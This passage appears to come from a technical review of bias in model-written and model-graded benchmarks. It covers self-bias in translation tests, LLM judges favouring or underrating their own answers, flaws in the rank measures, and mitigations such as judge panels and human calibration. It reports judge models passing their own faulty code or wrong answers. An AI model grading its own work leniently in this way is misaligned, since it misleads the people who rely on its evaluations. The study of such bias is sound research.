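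In Pombal and colleagues' pairings of writers and judges, Qwen judges often ranked systems more accurately on items written by Qwen models than on items written by Claude, which was otherwise the best writer. The suggested reason is that a judge may be more likely to give its verdict in the required format when a model from its own family wrote the material. A judge's behaviour can therefore depend on who wrote the items even without favouritism, and then the bias from writing and the bias from grading need not be additive.

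### Problems with the rank measure

The baseline is the two peers' tests, so a model can look self-biased because its peers grade inaccurately. If Gemini and GPT both marked Claude down for its style, Claude would get a negative figure even if it graded every translation fairly.

This worry is smaller in the writing-only condition, because the same program scores all the tests. Google makes both MetricX and Gemini, but a constant bias towards Gemini would raise its scores equally on all three tests and so cancel out. However, MetricX must compare an English translation with a source text in Bemba or Aymara, and it may not process those languages well. Xu and colleagues leave a large-scale check by human graders to later work.

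A second problem is that the ranks of three models always add up to 6 if there are no ties, so when one model's rank improves, its rivals' average rank must get worse. Suppose three models are equally good and would each average rank 2 on a neutral test, but each favours itself by 0.2 ranks on its own test. It then averages 1.8 there, which leaves 4.2 for its two rivals, or 2.1 each. Every model therefore averages 1.8 on its own test and 2.1 on its peers' tests, and the measure gives −0.3, although each model favours itself by only 0.2 ranks.

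If each of three models favours itself by *x* ranks, the measure gives −(*x* + *x*/2), or −1.5*x*. The extra *x*/2 comes from the peers' favouritism towards themselves. This inflation shrinks as the number of models grows, because each model's gain is spread over more rivals. With *n* models, *x* is inflated by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1).

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of measure on grading alone, with eight newer models, questions from practising physicians and no ties. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. With eight models, the correction factor is only 8/7, which reduces the figure to about 1.07 positions.

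The basic finding holds despite the inflation, because if there are no ties and no model favours itself, every figure is zero, whatever the factor. But the inflation makes the effect look larger than the number of places a model gains, and it makes the figures for single models unreliable. If one of the three models in the example stopped favouring itself while the other two continued, it would average 2.0 on its own test and still get 2.1 on theirs. Its measured self-bias would be −0.1 even though it is fair.

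This can be undone for the writing-only results, because MetricX grades finely enough that ties should be rare. If each author's gain comes equally from its two rivals, the published −0.124, −0.239 and −0.093 correspond to real gains of about 0.06 places for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT and 0.02 for Claude. GPT's gain is about one place on every fifth text. Claude's is close to zero, and most of its published figure comes from the other two models' gains.

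#### Ties

Language models that grade answers often produce ties because they have only six marks to choose from. The ranks in each column of the second table should add up to 6, but they add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, which suggests that tied models share the better rank. If so, the factor of 1.5 is no longer exact, and ties can also shift the bias onto the wrong model.

Suppose again that three models are equally good, and a fair judge would give each translation a 5. Model A gives its own translations a 6, so on its test A is first and B and C are joint second. B and C grade fairly, so on their tests all three models are joint first. A ranks first on every test, so its self-bias is 1 − 1 = 0. B has rank 1 on its own test and an average rank of 1.5 on its peers' tests, so its self-bias is −0.5, and so is C's. B and C therefore appear to favour themselves, although A is the only unfair judge.

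Subtracting each test's average rank from the three ranks on that test removes much of this distortion. Claude's self-bias when it both writes and grades the test then shrinks from the published −0.55 to −0.44, GPT's grows from −0.29 to −0.40, and Gemini's stays at −0.26. The gap between Claude and GPT therefore narrows from 0.26 to 0.04.

The average over the three models is −0.37 with or without this adjustment. Dividing it by 1.5 gives a gain of about a quarter of a place for a model that writes and grades its own test. This gain is small, but these models are close enough in quality for it to change the winner. The same bias would move a model's rank much less if its rivals were far better or far worse.

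### Repetitive writing in languages a model knows poorly

To explain why a model translates its own texts better than other models do, Xu and colleagues propose that each model has its own "dialect", a small set of phrases and patterns it relies on when writing in a language it handles poorly. In their account, each model handles its own dialect better than other models do.

The researchers first tested a simpler explanation. In the main experiment, the models wrote both the source text and a reference translation, so they might have avoided passages they couldn't translate well. (*Auto-Arena* (2024) makes a similar objection to earlier systems that told the model writing the questions to ask only those it was confident about.) When the models wrote only the source text, the average MetricX error score on Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.7 to 8.5, while the score on Claude's rose only from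 3.9 to 4.1. This suggests that Gemini had tailored its texts strongly and Claude only slightly.

Removing the reference translation didn't remove the self-bias. For models that both wrote the test and graded the answers in Bemba, self-bias went from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini, from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT, and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.

#### Similarity and repetition

Xu and colleagues looked for dialects by measuring how many short character sequences two texts share, using a score called chrF. For each text, they averaged the scores for the five most similar texts by the same model on other topics. They then did the same with the texts by each of the other models.

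In Bemba, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled a rival's. GPT's texts had a similarity score of 37.8 among themselves and 32.3 against those of Gemini, the closer of its two rivals, a margin of 5.5 points. The margin was 3.1 points for Gemini and 2.2 for Claude. In the English texts written for translation into Bemba, the margins fell to 0.3 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude, while GPT's fell to 1.9 and was still noticeable.

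All three models also used a narrower vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than human writers did. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, while none of Claude's did. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, ends by repeating a single word dozens of times. When Gemini translated this text, it left out the repetition and finished the sentence normally.

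Xu and colleagues propose that such repairs directly cause self-bias, but the repairs are too rare to explain much of it. Of 400 texts in the two languages, 89 by Gemini had broken down in this way. The published percentages imply that Gemini's translations removed the repetition from 12 of those 89, GPT's from 8 and Claude's from 5. Even if each extra repair had moved Gemini up two places, its average rank over the 400 texts would have improved by less than 0.04. GPT had only 23 broken texts, and in Aymara it repaired them less often than Gemini or Claude did.

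The amount of repetition doesn't predict the size of the bias either. Gemini repeated itself far more than GPT but gained less from writing the test. Claude never fell into repetition, which fits its tiny gain from writing, but repetition can hardly explain why Claude had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and graded the test.

#### Choosing more varied texts

The best evidence for the dialect theory comes from an experiment by Xu and colleagues. From each model's 200 texts per language, they picked the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. They measured self-bias on each subset and averaged the results over Bemba and Aymara.

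| | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Writing only, random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writing only, least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| Both, most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Both, random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Both, least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

In the writing-only condition, the more varied texts produced less self-bias for all three models, and the differences are statistically significant. Claude's improvement is the largest in the table, at 0.25, compared with 0.10 for GPT and 0.07 for Gemini, although the paper describes Claude's as more modest.

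The experiment doesn't prove that variety itself is responsible, because texts that resemble one another may also be simpler or cluster on certain topics. Xu and colleagues considered having a model paraphrase all the texts to make them equally varied, but that model could add its own patterns to them.

The lower half of the table is more useful for seeing how writing and grading combine, because both conditions use the same texts. If the two biases added up, choosing varied texts would reduce the writing-only bias and the combined bias by the same amount. For Claude, it reduced the writing-only bias by 0.25 but the combined bias by less than 0.09. Claude gained nothing from having written its most varied texts, but its self-bias was −0.60 when it also graded them, so almost all of its advantage must come from the grading.

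GPT's combined bias barely changed, while Gemini's fell twice as much as its writing-only bias did. A developer who filters for variety should expect less bias from the writing, but should still use a grader other than the model that wrote the test.

### When the source texts are in English

Tests with English source texts show little of the bias, as we would expect if poor command of a language causes it. When the models wrote and graded English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the six self-bias figures ranged from −0.15 to +0.14, with no consistent direction. For translation from those languages into English, the figures ranged from −0.16 to −0.62.

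The writing-only figures fit this account for two of the models. Gemini's bias was −0.17 with Bemba and Aymara texts and +0.02 with English ones, while GPT's was −0.24 and +0.05. Claude had little bias in either direction.

The grading-only figures show the same contrast, however, and the models' repetitive Bemba can't explain it there, because people wrote all the source texts in this condition. For translation into English, the self-bias was −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT and −0.30 for Claude. For translation out of English, it was −0.11, +0.05 and +0.10.

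Reversing the direction also changes the language of the translations that the judge reads. A model may have a more recognisable style in English than in Bemba, and so favour its own English more. It may also misread a Bemba sentence in the same way when translating it and when judging the translation, much as a model that writes a test can make the same mistake in the answer key and in its own answers. The study doesn't test either idea. The next section discusses why judges favour their own answers.

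Kurdish is a partial exception to the main result. Gemini showed no self-bias in Kurdish when it both wrote the test and graded the answers (+0.005). Xu and colleagues attribute this to Kurdish having more written material than the other three languages. GPT's figure of −0.15, which is smaller than usual, fits that explanation. Claude's fits less well, because the four-language average implies a figure of about −0.42 in Kurdish.

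Xu and colleagues also had each model write chat prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena and grade the answers. Such prompts can leave a judge a lot of freedom. One English example includes the question "what unseen current shapes the City's final line?"

| Self-bias on chat prompts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.02 | −0.21 | +0.01 |
| Korean | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Bemba | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.18 |

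As the theory predicts, Gemini and Claude show almost no self-bias in English and Korean and a clear self-bias in Bemba. GPT's self-bias is about −0.2 in all three languages, so its command of the language makes no difference. The paper's summary says self-bias is near zero in well-resourced languages, but this is true of only two of the three models. Because the same model always wrote the test and graded the answers, we can't tell from these results whether GPT gains from the writing or the grading.

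The theory could be tested on newer models. If weak command of a language causes the advantage from writing the test, that advantage should shrink as models learn to write better Bemba. The advantage from grading need not shrink with it, and Ansari and colleagues found that it was still substantial in English in 2026.

### Evidence from search tests

Tests of search engines also split into writing the queries and grading, which means labelling how relevant each passage is to a query. Many search systems now contain a language model, so a test by GPT-4 might favour systems built on GPT models.

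*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found little or no such favouritism when models wrote only the queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same 2023 search competition and found signs that GPT-based systems gained an advantage on GPT-4's queries. The disagreement isn't surprising, because both conclusions about the queries rest largely on reading plots, and GPT-4 wrote only 18 of the 82 queries.

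Rahmani and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts each system's score from the type of system, the source of the query and the judge. It can measure favouritism in grading but not the advantage from writing, because it has no term for a GPT-based system answering a GPT-4 query. Using GPT-4 as judge instead of people raised scores in general by an estimated 0.069 on one standard measure of search quality and 0.207 on a second. The extra gain for GPT-based systems, which would reflect favouritism, was small. It was 0.032 on the first measure and 0.018 on the second, and the 0.018 could be chance.

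### What such tests are still good for

Xu and colleagues still recommend tests that one model writes and grades for well-resourced languages, with a filter for variety, and for ranking models clearly weaker than the one that wrote the test. They advise particular caution when the models are close in ability or perform poorly in the test's language.

To support the second use, they had Gemini, GPT and Claude each write and grade a Bemba test for three open-weight models. All three tests ranked Gemma3-27B first, Mistral-Large second and Qwen3-32B third. The average ranks were similar, differing most for Qwen3, which GPT placed about a quarter of a rank lower than Gemini and Claude did.

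The paper takes this as evidence that self-bias doesn't distort rankings when the gap in quality is large. But none of the three authors took part in that ranking, so there was no author's score to inflate. The result supports the narrower claim that different authors largely agree about models other than themselves. A developer can therefore use a strong model to compare several weaker ones, as long as the ranking excludes the strong model itself.

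## Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by using the other judges' rankings as the standard. Other studies use different standards, and the choice affects how large the bias appears and sometimes whether judges appear to favor their own answers or underrate them.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge that is lenient with every model gains nothing by it, so an exact definition has to subtract general leniency:

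self-preference = (judge's mark for its own answers − the mark they deserve) − (judge's mark for others' answers − the mark they deserve)

If a judge gives its own answers 8.5 when they deserve 8, and other models' answers 7.2 when they deserve 7, it overrates its own by 0.5 and the others by 0.2. Its self-preference is the difference, 0.3. It scores its own answers 1.3 marks higher than the others, but they deserve to be 1 mark higher.

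To apply the formula, a researcher needs a way to find the deserved mark. They must also decide which other models' answers make a fair comparison, because some answers are harder to grade than others.

### Answers that a computer can check

The score an answer deserves is easiest to determine when a program can check whether the answer is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short coding tasks. Each of 11 judges compared its own answer with those of seven opponents, judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

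Most of the self-preference that Chen, Wei and colleagues saw was justified. On the mathematics problems, the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer in 55% of comparisons. When it chose its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. They call this harmful self-preference, and on the mathematics and knowledge questions it was more common in stronger models.

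The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and the rate was 100% against five of them but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five are mostly weak models that would seldom solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B fails, so each 100% may be based on only a few cases.

Another problem is that the comparison uses only questions the judge got wrong, and a model that can't answer a question is likely to grade answers to it poorly, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measuring how much more often the judge voted for its own. For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, the paper used answers that other models had judged inferior.

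| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62% | +19 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 31% | −5 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended instructions | 50% | 0 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on questions that are hard for them. But this share varies a lot. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of measured self-preference on the three kinds of checkable task remains after controlling for that uncertainty, though the mathematics result comes from only 20 wrong answers.

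The control suits the question of who gains from a test because a judge that overrates everyone's wrong answers equally grades badly but gets no special benefit. The substitute answers could still be worse than the judge's own, even though both are wrong, so Roytburg and colleagues also ran the comparison with only those substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent but statistically noisier.

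### Itemised rubrics

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges and found that having them answer narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark does not remove the bias towards their own answers, even when every criterion is objective.

They took two tests that software can score. In IFEval, a criterion might be that the answer contains no commas. In LiveCodeBench, each criterion is whether a program passes a particular hidden check. The judge gives its verdict without running anything, and the researchers then compare it with the true result. Their measure is a ratio:

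ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, eight were clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78, and GPT-5's was 20.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed faulty code, so the bottom of its ratio is small, and a modest number of mistakes on its own code can make the ratio very large. GPT-5's bugs may also be unusually hard to spot, because a strong programmer's bugs are subtle. Pombal, Rei and Martins grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that were hardest to grade and was zero in the easiest group.

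When five judges decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's code was still 4.2, although GPT-5 had only one vote. Whenever the panel accepted faulty code, at least two unrelated judges must have accepted it, so a good part of the 20 probably comes from bugs that other judges would miss too.

HealthBench tests medical conversations with human-written rubrics that call for more judgement. Measured against a panel's majority verdict, and after adjustment for general leniency, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model raised its own by 10.9. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit.

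On IFEval, judges using an itemised rubric still showed much less self-preference than judges comparing two answers side by side. Asking for a single overall score worked about as well as the rubric, so the gain seems to come from scoring each answer separately.

### Open-ended answers without a key

For essays or advice, the standard has to come from people or other models. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold judge". Its DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a model picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judge picks that answer.

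Comparison with a gold judge can reverse the apparent direction of a model's bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, but the gold judge gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself by that standard. It would seem to favour itself if compared only with Llama, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%.

However, the DBG score has a serious flaw when the judge is weak. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, so if the gold judge prefers that answer only 8% of the time, the DBG score is 42 points without any favouritism. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude from such results that smaller models are more biased, but the control in the table above suggests guessing instead. Roytburg and colleagues reused the published answers from this study and found that Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its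 own inferior answers half the time and for other models' inferior answers just as often.

The gold judge's accuracy also needs to be checked. On 100 pairs of answers, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from the annotators. With that much disagreement, a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is too imprecise to validate the gold judge for measuring differences of two or three points, the size found for most of the larger judges.

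*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

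Some judges choose differently when the order of the answers changes, so this count needs a baseline. To provide one, the researchers had the same judge compare equal pairs from two other models, one of which they had named in advance as the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of its pairs and the target's in 43% of the baseline pairs, a self-preference of 0.31. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%, a self-preference of −0.23.

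The baseline probably doesn't cancel general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The choice of target is arbitrary, so a preference for length helps the target in some pairs and hurts it in others, and the baseline hardly changes. A judge that writes and prefers long answers will therefore still get a positive score. That counts as self-preference under the definition above if the length adds nothing to quality, but other models that write long answers would also benefit from the judge's preference.

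"Equal quality" here also means that GPT-5 and Gemini rated the answers as equal, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. If both overrate Claude's answers, the alternatives they rate as equal are actually better, and Claude is right to pick them. A check against three human experts, on pairs chosen to be difficult, found 80% agreement about which answers were equal.

### Some judges mark themselves down

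Of the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Most of these judges would distort a ranking, but reporting only the average bias across all 20, which is 0.02, would make self-preference seem almost nonexistent.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread among ten judges on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. They converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses as in chess, and compared each model's rating of itself with the average rating the other judges gave it. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 requests, self-ratings ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it.

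The signs of the percentages are more informative than their sizes. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink all the percentages without changing any verdict.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ten newer models. To remove the influence of writing style, the experiment had models select sentences instead of writing them. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated the 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one.

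Chae and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, while Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points below. Much of Kimi's higher rating was deserved, since nearly every judge rated its selections highly. Average self-preference was 0.003 points after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. Their conclusion that self-preference disappears is true only of the average. When they let the effect differ between judges, it varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points.

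In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can process images write 54,000 captions and grade all of them. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions. They report this preference in standard deviations, which show how far a judge stands out from the other judges but not how many marks a caption gains.

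A judge's bias in one study also poorly predicts its bias in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down heavily on everyday requests, showed no bias on IFEval, and was too lenient with its own code on LiveCodeBench. Some of this variation arises because the studies measured bias differently, but any correction would have to be estimated separately for each judge and kind of task.

### Why a judge might favour its own text

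Researchers have proposed three reasons why a judge model might prefer its own answers. It may recognise its own writing, favour text that is predictable to it, or be influenced by being told who the author is. All three could operate at once.

#### Recognising its own writing

The recognition theory goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They found that a model's preference for its own text rose roughly linearly with its ability to tell that text from other text. Because a third factor could have caused both, they also changed the ability directly by further training models on the recognition task, which made them almost perfect at it. For comparison, they trained models on other properties of the text.

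Pombal, Rei and Martins found the same link in nine judges with published weights. They asked each judge whether it had written a given program, then grouped the programs it had written by its answer. The self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for programs the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits the theory, but cause and effect could be reversed, because a judge may guess that it wrote a program when the program looks correct to it.

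The control by Roytburg and colleagues casts some doubt on the original setting. They reran the 2024 experiments on news summaries, and both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave less credit to their own inferior summaries than to other models' inferior summaries. If recognition was at work there, it wasn't producing net favouritism. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another OpenAI model's judgement.)

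#### Predictable text

A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so when it reads its own text, it finds the text unsurprising, or low in perplexity. Chae and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri that judges give higher marks to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. If so, a judge would favour its own answers without needing to recognise them, and would equally favour those of a rival that wrote the same way.

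The theory predicts that self-preference disappears when the judge's own text and other models' text are equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this using only the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was still 1.48, so predictability can't fully explain self-preference on code. On HealthBench it was 1.03, but the nine judges in this test averaged about 1 there anyway, so there was no self-preference to explain.

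Chae and colleagues also treat their story experiment as evidence against the theory. Each model made characteristic choices from a list, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge should therefore have found its own selections the most familiar, yet on average it didn't favour them. But people had fixed the wording of the list in advance, so no selection contained sentences that the judge would have been likely to write. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary answers, which models word themselves.

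#### Stated authorship

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed the judge a label naming the source of each selection, and half of the labels were false. They matched selections that the judge had rated about equally without source labels, then presented each one both as "your own selection" and as another language model's.

Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale under the "own" label than under the "other" label, and the true source made no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label and lower ratings under the "other" label. GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings under the "other" label but did not raise them under the "own" label, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings under the "own" label but did not lower them under the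 "other" label.

The effect was smaller for research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The label lowered the feasibility rating, so it doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

This is the clearest causal evidence for any of the three mechanisms, because the judge rated the same material both times. The mechanism matters least for most tests, because the judge isn't told who wrote an answer. It matters more when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the set-up often makes it clear who wrote the draft.

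### What reduces the bias

#### Hiding the author

After the label experiment, there is no good reason to leave names in, but removing them doesn't hide style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style, and the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. Hiding the style may not explain all of that fall. If a strong model's rewriting makes the two answers more alike in quality, the gold judge's verdicts move closer to 50%, and the DBG score of a judge that often guesses will shrink even if hiding the style had no effect. Rewriting also means that the judge no longer grades what the model wrote.

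#### Panels of judges

A panel dilutes each judge's bias, and some biases cancel because they have opposite signs. On LiveCodeBench, the five-judge vote cut the ratio for GPT-5's code to 4.2 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Voting can't remove mistakes that the judges share. Pombal, Rei and Martins looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed, so any "pass" was an error. The five judges wrongly passed the same answers more often than chance would predict. A panel can also exclude judges from the same family as the model being graded. Different models then face different judges, so the organisers have to adjust for how strict each judge is.

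Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the panel's consensus. The network uses how closely each answer resembles what the judge would have written to adjust how much the judge's verdict changes the Elo ratings. On their 100 requests, a model's rating of itself differed from the other judges' average by −21% to +56% before the adjustment and by −15% to +4% after it. The ratings' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

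The narrower gap was almost guaranteed because the network was trained to match the consensus, so the evidence that the method helps is the better match with human rankings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method would reinforce any bias most of the judges share and can make an unusually good judge slightly worse.

#### Changing how the judge decides

Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on a majority of the five won. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased judges. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat with a self-preference of about 0.21.

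Asking a judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict has had mixed results. In the mathematics experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues, it reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one from 57% to 19%. Using the control for other models' wrong answers, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some judges but increased self-preference in several Qwen models.

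Both results can be true, because reasoning makes a judge more accurate overall but may correct its mistakes about other models' answers faster than its mistakes about the judge's own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval seems to be an example. With reasoning, its share of correct verdicts rose from 84% to 92%, while its self-preference ratio rose from about 1 to about 1.6, although the margins of error overlap. Its grading improved for every model, but it may have corrected a smaller share of the undeserved passes it gave its own answers.

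#### Calibration against human grades

The most direct way to correct a judge's bias is to have people grade a sample of each model's answers, measure how far the judge's marks differ from theirs, and subtract the difference. Chen, Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues collected human judgements, but used them to check a method rather than to correct a judge in this way.

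The main obstacle is the number of human grades needed. If people and the judge disagree on 26% of pass-or-fail verdicts, as people and the gold judge did on their pairs, then 100 human grades are enough to estimate the judge's error for one model to within about 10 percentage points. Getting within 4 points, slightly less than GPT-5's bonus to itself on HealthBench, takes about 620 grades for each model. The grades also have to come from the same kind of task, since a judge's bias can change sign from one task to another. This much grading is affordable for a high-stakes test of a few models, but it would cost far more than the test itself if a developer generates a cheap new test every month.

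## Whether the advantage extends to the author's family

A developer can try to avoid self-bias by having one of its models write the test and another take it. For example, GPT-4o might write items for GPT-4o mini, or an older Claude model might write them for a newer one. This helps only if other models in the author's family gain less from the test than the author would.

A relative's gain needs its own measure. Let A be the author, R a relative of A, and B an author unrelated to either:

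family advantage of R = (R's score on A's test − R's score on B's test) − (unrelated models' average on A's test − their average on B's test)

This formula excludes A's own scores, and mixing A's advantage with its relatives' distorts the measurement of both. Suppose A gains 5 points from writing the test and its relatives gain 2. If relatives make up half of the "other models" that A is compared with, A's measured advantage falls to 4. The family gaps that Zheng and colleagues report for BenchBench include each model's results on its own items. Such a gap can be positive even when models gain nothing on their relatives' items. In a family of two, if each model gains 5 points on its own items and nothing on the other's, the family gap is 2.5.

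The argument that relatives do gain runs as follows:

1. Relatives share training data, training methods or weights.
2. Because of this, they share more errors and more habits of style with one another than with other models.
3. An answer key that contains one model's errors, or a question in its style, therefore suits its relatives better than it suits other models.

Related models share training by definition, but a developer's name is an unreliable guide to which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of a 14,042-question test. Neither company has publicly stated a link between the two models.

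### Whether relatives make the same mistakes

The same paper used results from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When two models both missed a question on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

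Most of this agreement is not due to family. In a regression that also controlled for accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

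These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a relative gains from a faulty key. In the earlier example, 12% of the test's keys are wrong. If a relative and an unrelated model each miss 40% of those items, and the relative repeats the author's wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often, the relative gains 0.12 × 0.40 × 2.2, or about 0.1 percentage points on the whole test. With the two Hugging Face effects combined, it gains 0.7 points, compared with the author's own lead of 6 points.

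Close relatives could gain more. Two Llama models on HELM, one a version of the other that can also process images, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. That is 37 percentage points above the average pair and would add about 1.8 points on the test. Relatives may also miss more of the same questions, and the estimate leaves out any gain from that.

The paper then approximated a model-written key by treating the answers of each company's best model as correct and rescoring all the other models against them. Scores rose for weaker models, in some cases especially for those from the same company, and fell for stronger ones. A faulty key is therefore more likely to help a weaker model from its author's family than the author's successor. If a company tests a new model with a key from the old one, the new model loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question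 the old model got wrong.

Random choice is too low a baseline for these comparisons, because some wrong options would tempt almost any test-taker. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer ten sets of questions five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how often the two would agree by chance.

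Tieman and Markou also measured how similar the models' writing was, using separate answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed two responses together and checked how much space this saved compared with compressing each alone. Compressing them together saves more space when the responses have many sequences in common. They then removed the part of the similarity that came only from how often each character appeared.

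Models that wrote similar text also tended to make the same errors. Average agreement on errors beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship had the same direction on all ten sets of questions after adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. It is also little evidence about siblings, since the paper classes 700 of its 703 pairs as non-siblings. The result suggests that similarity of output could identify related models better than company names do.

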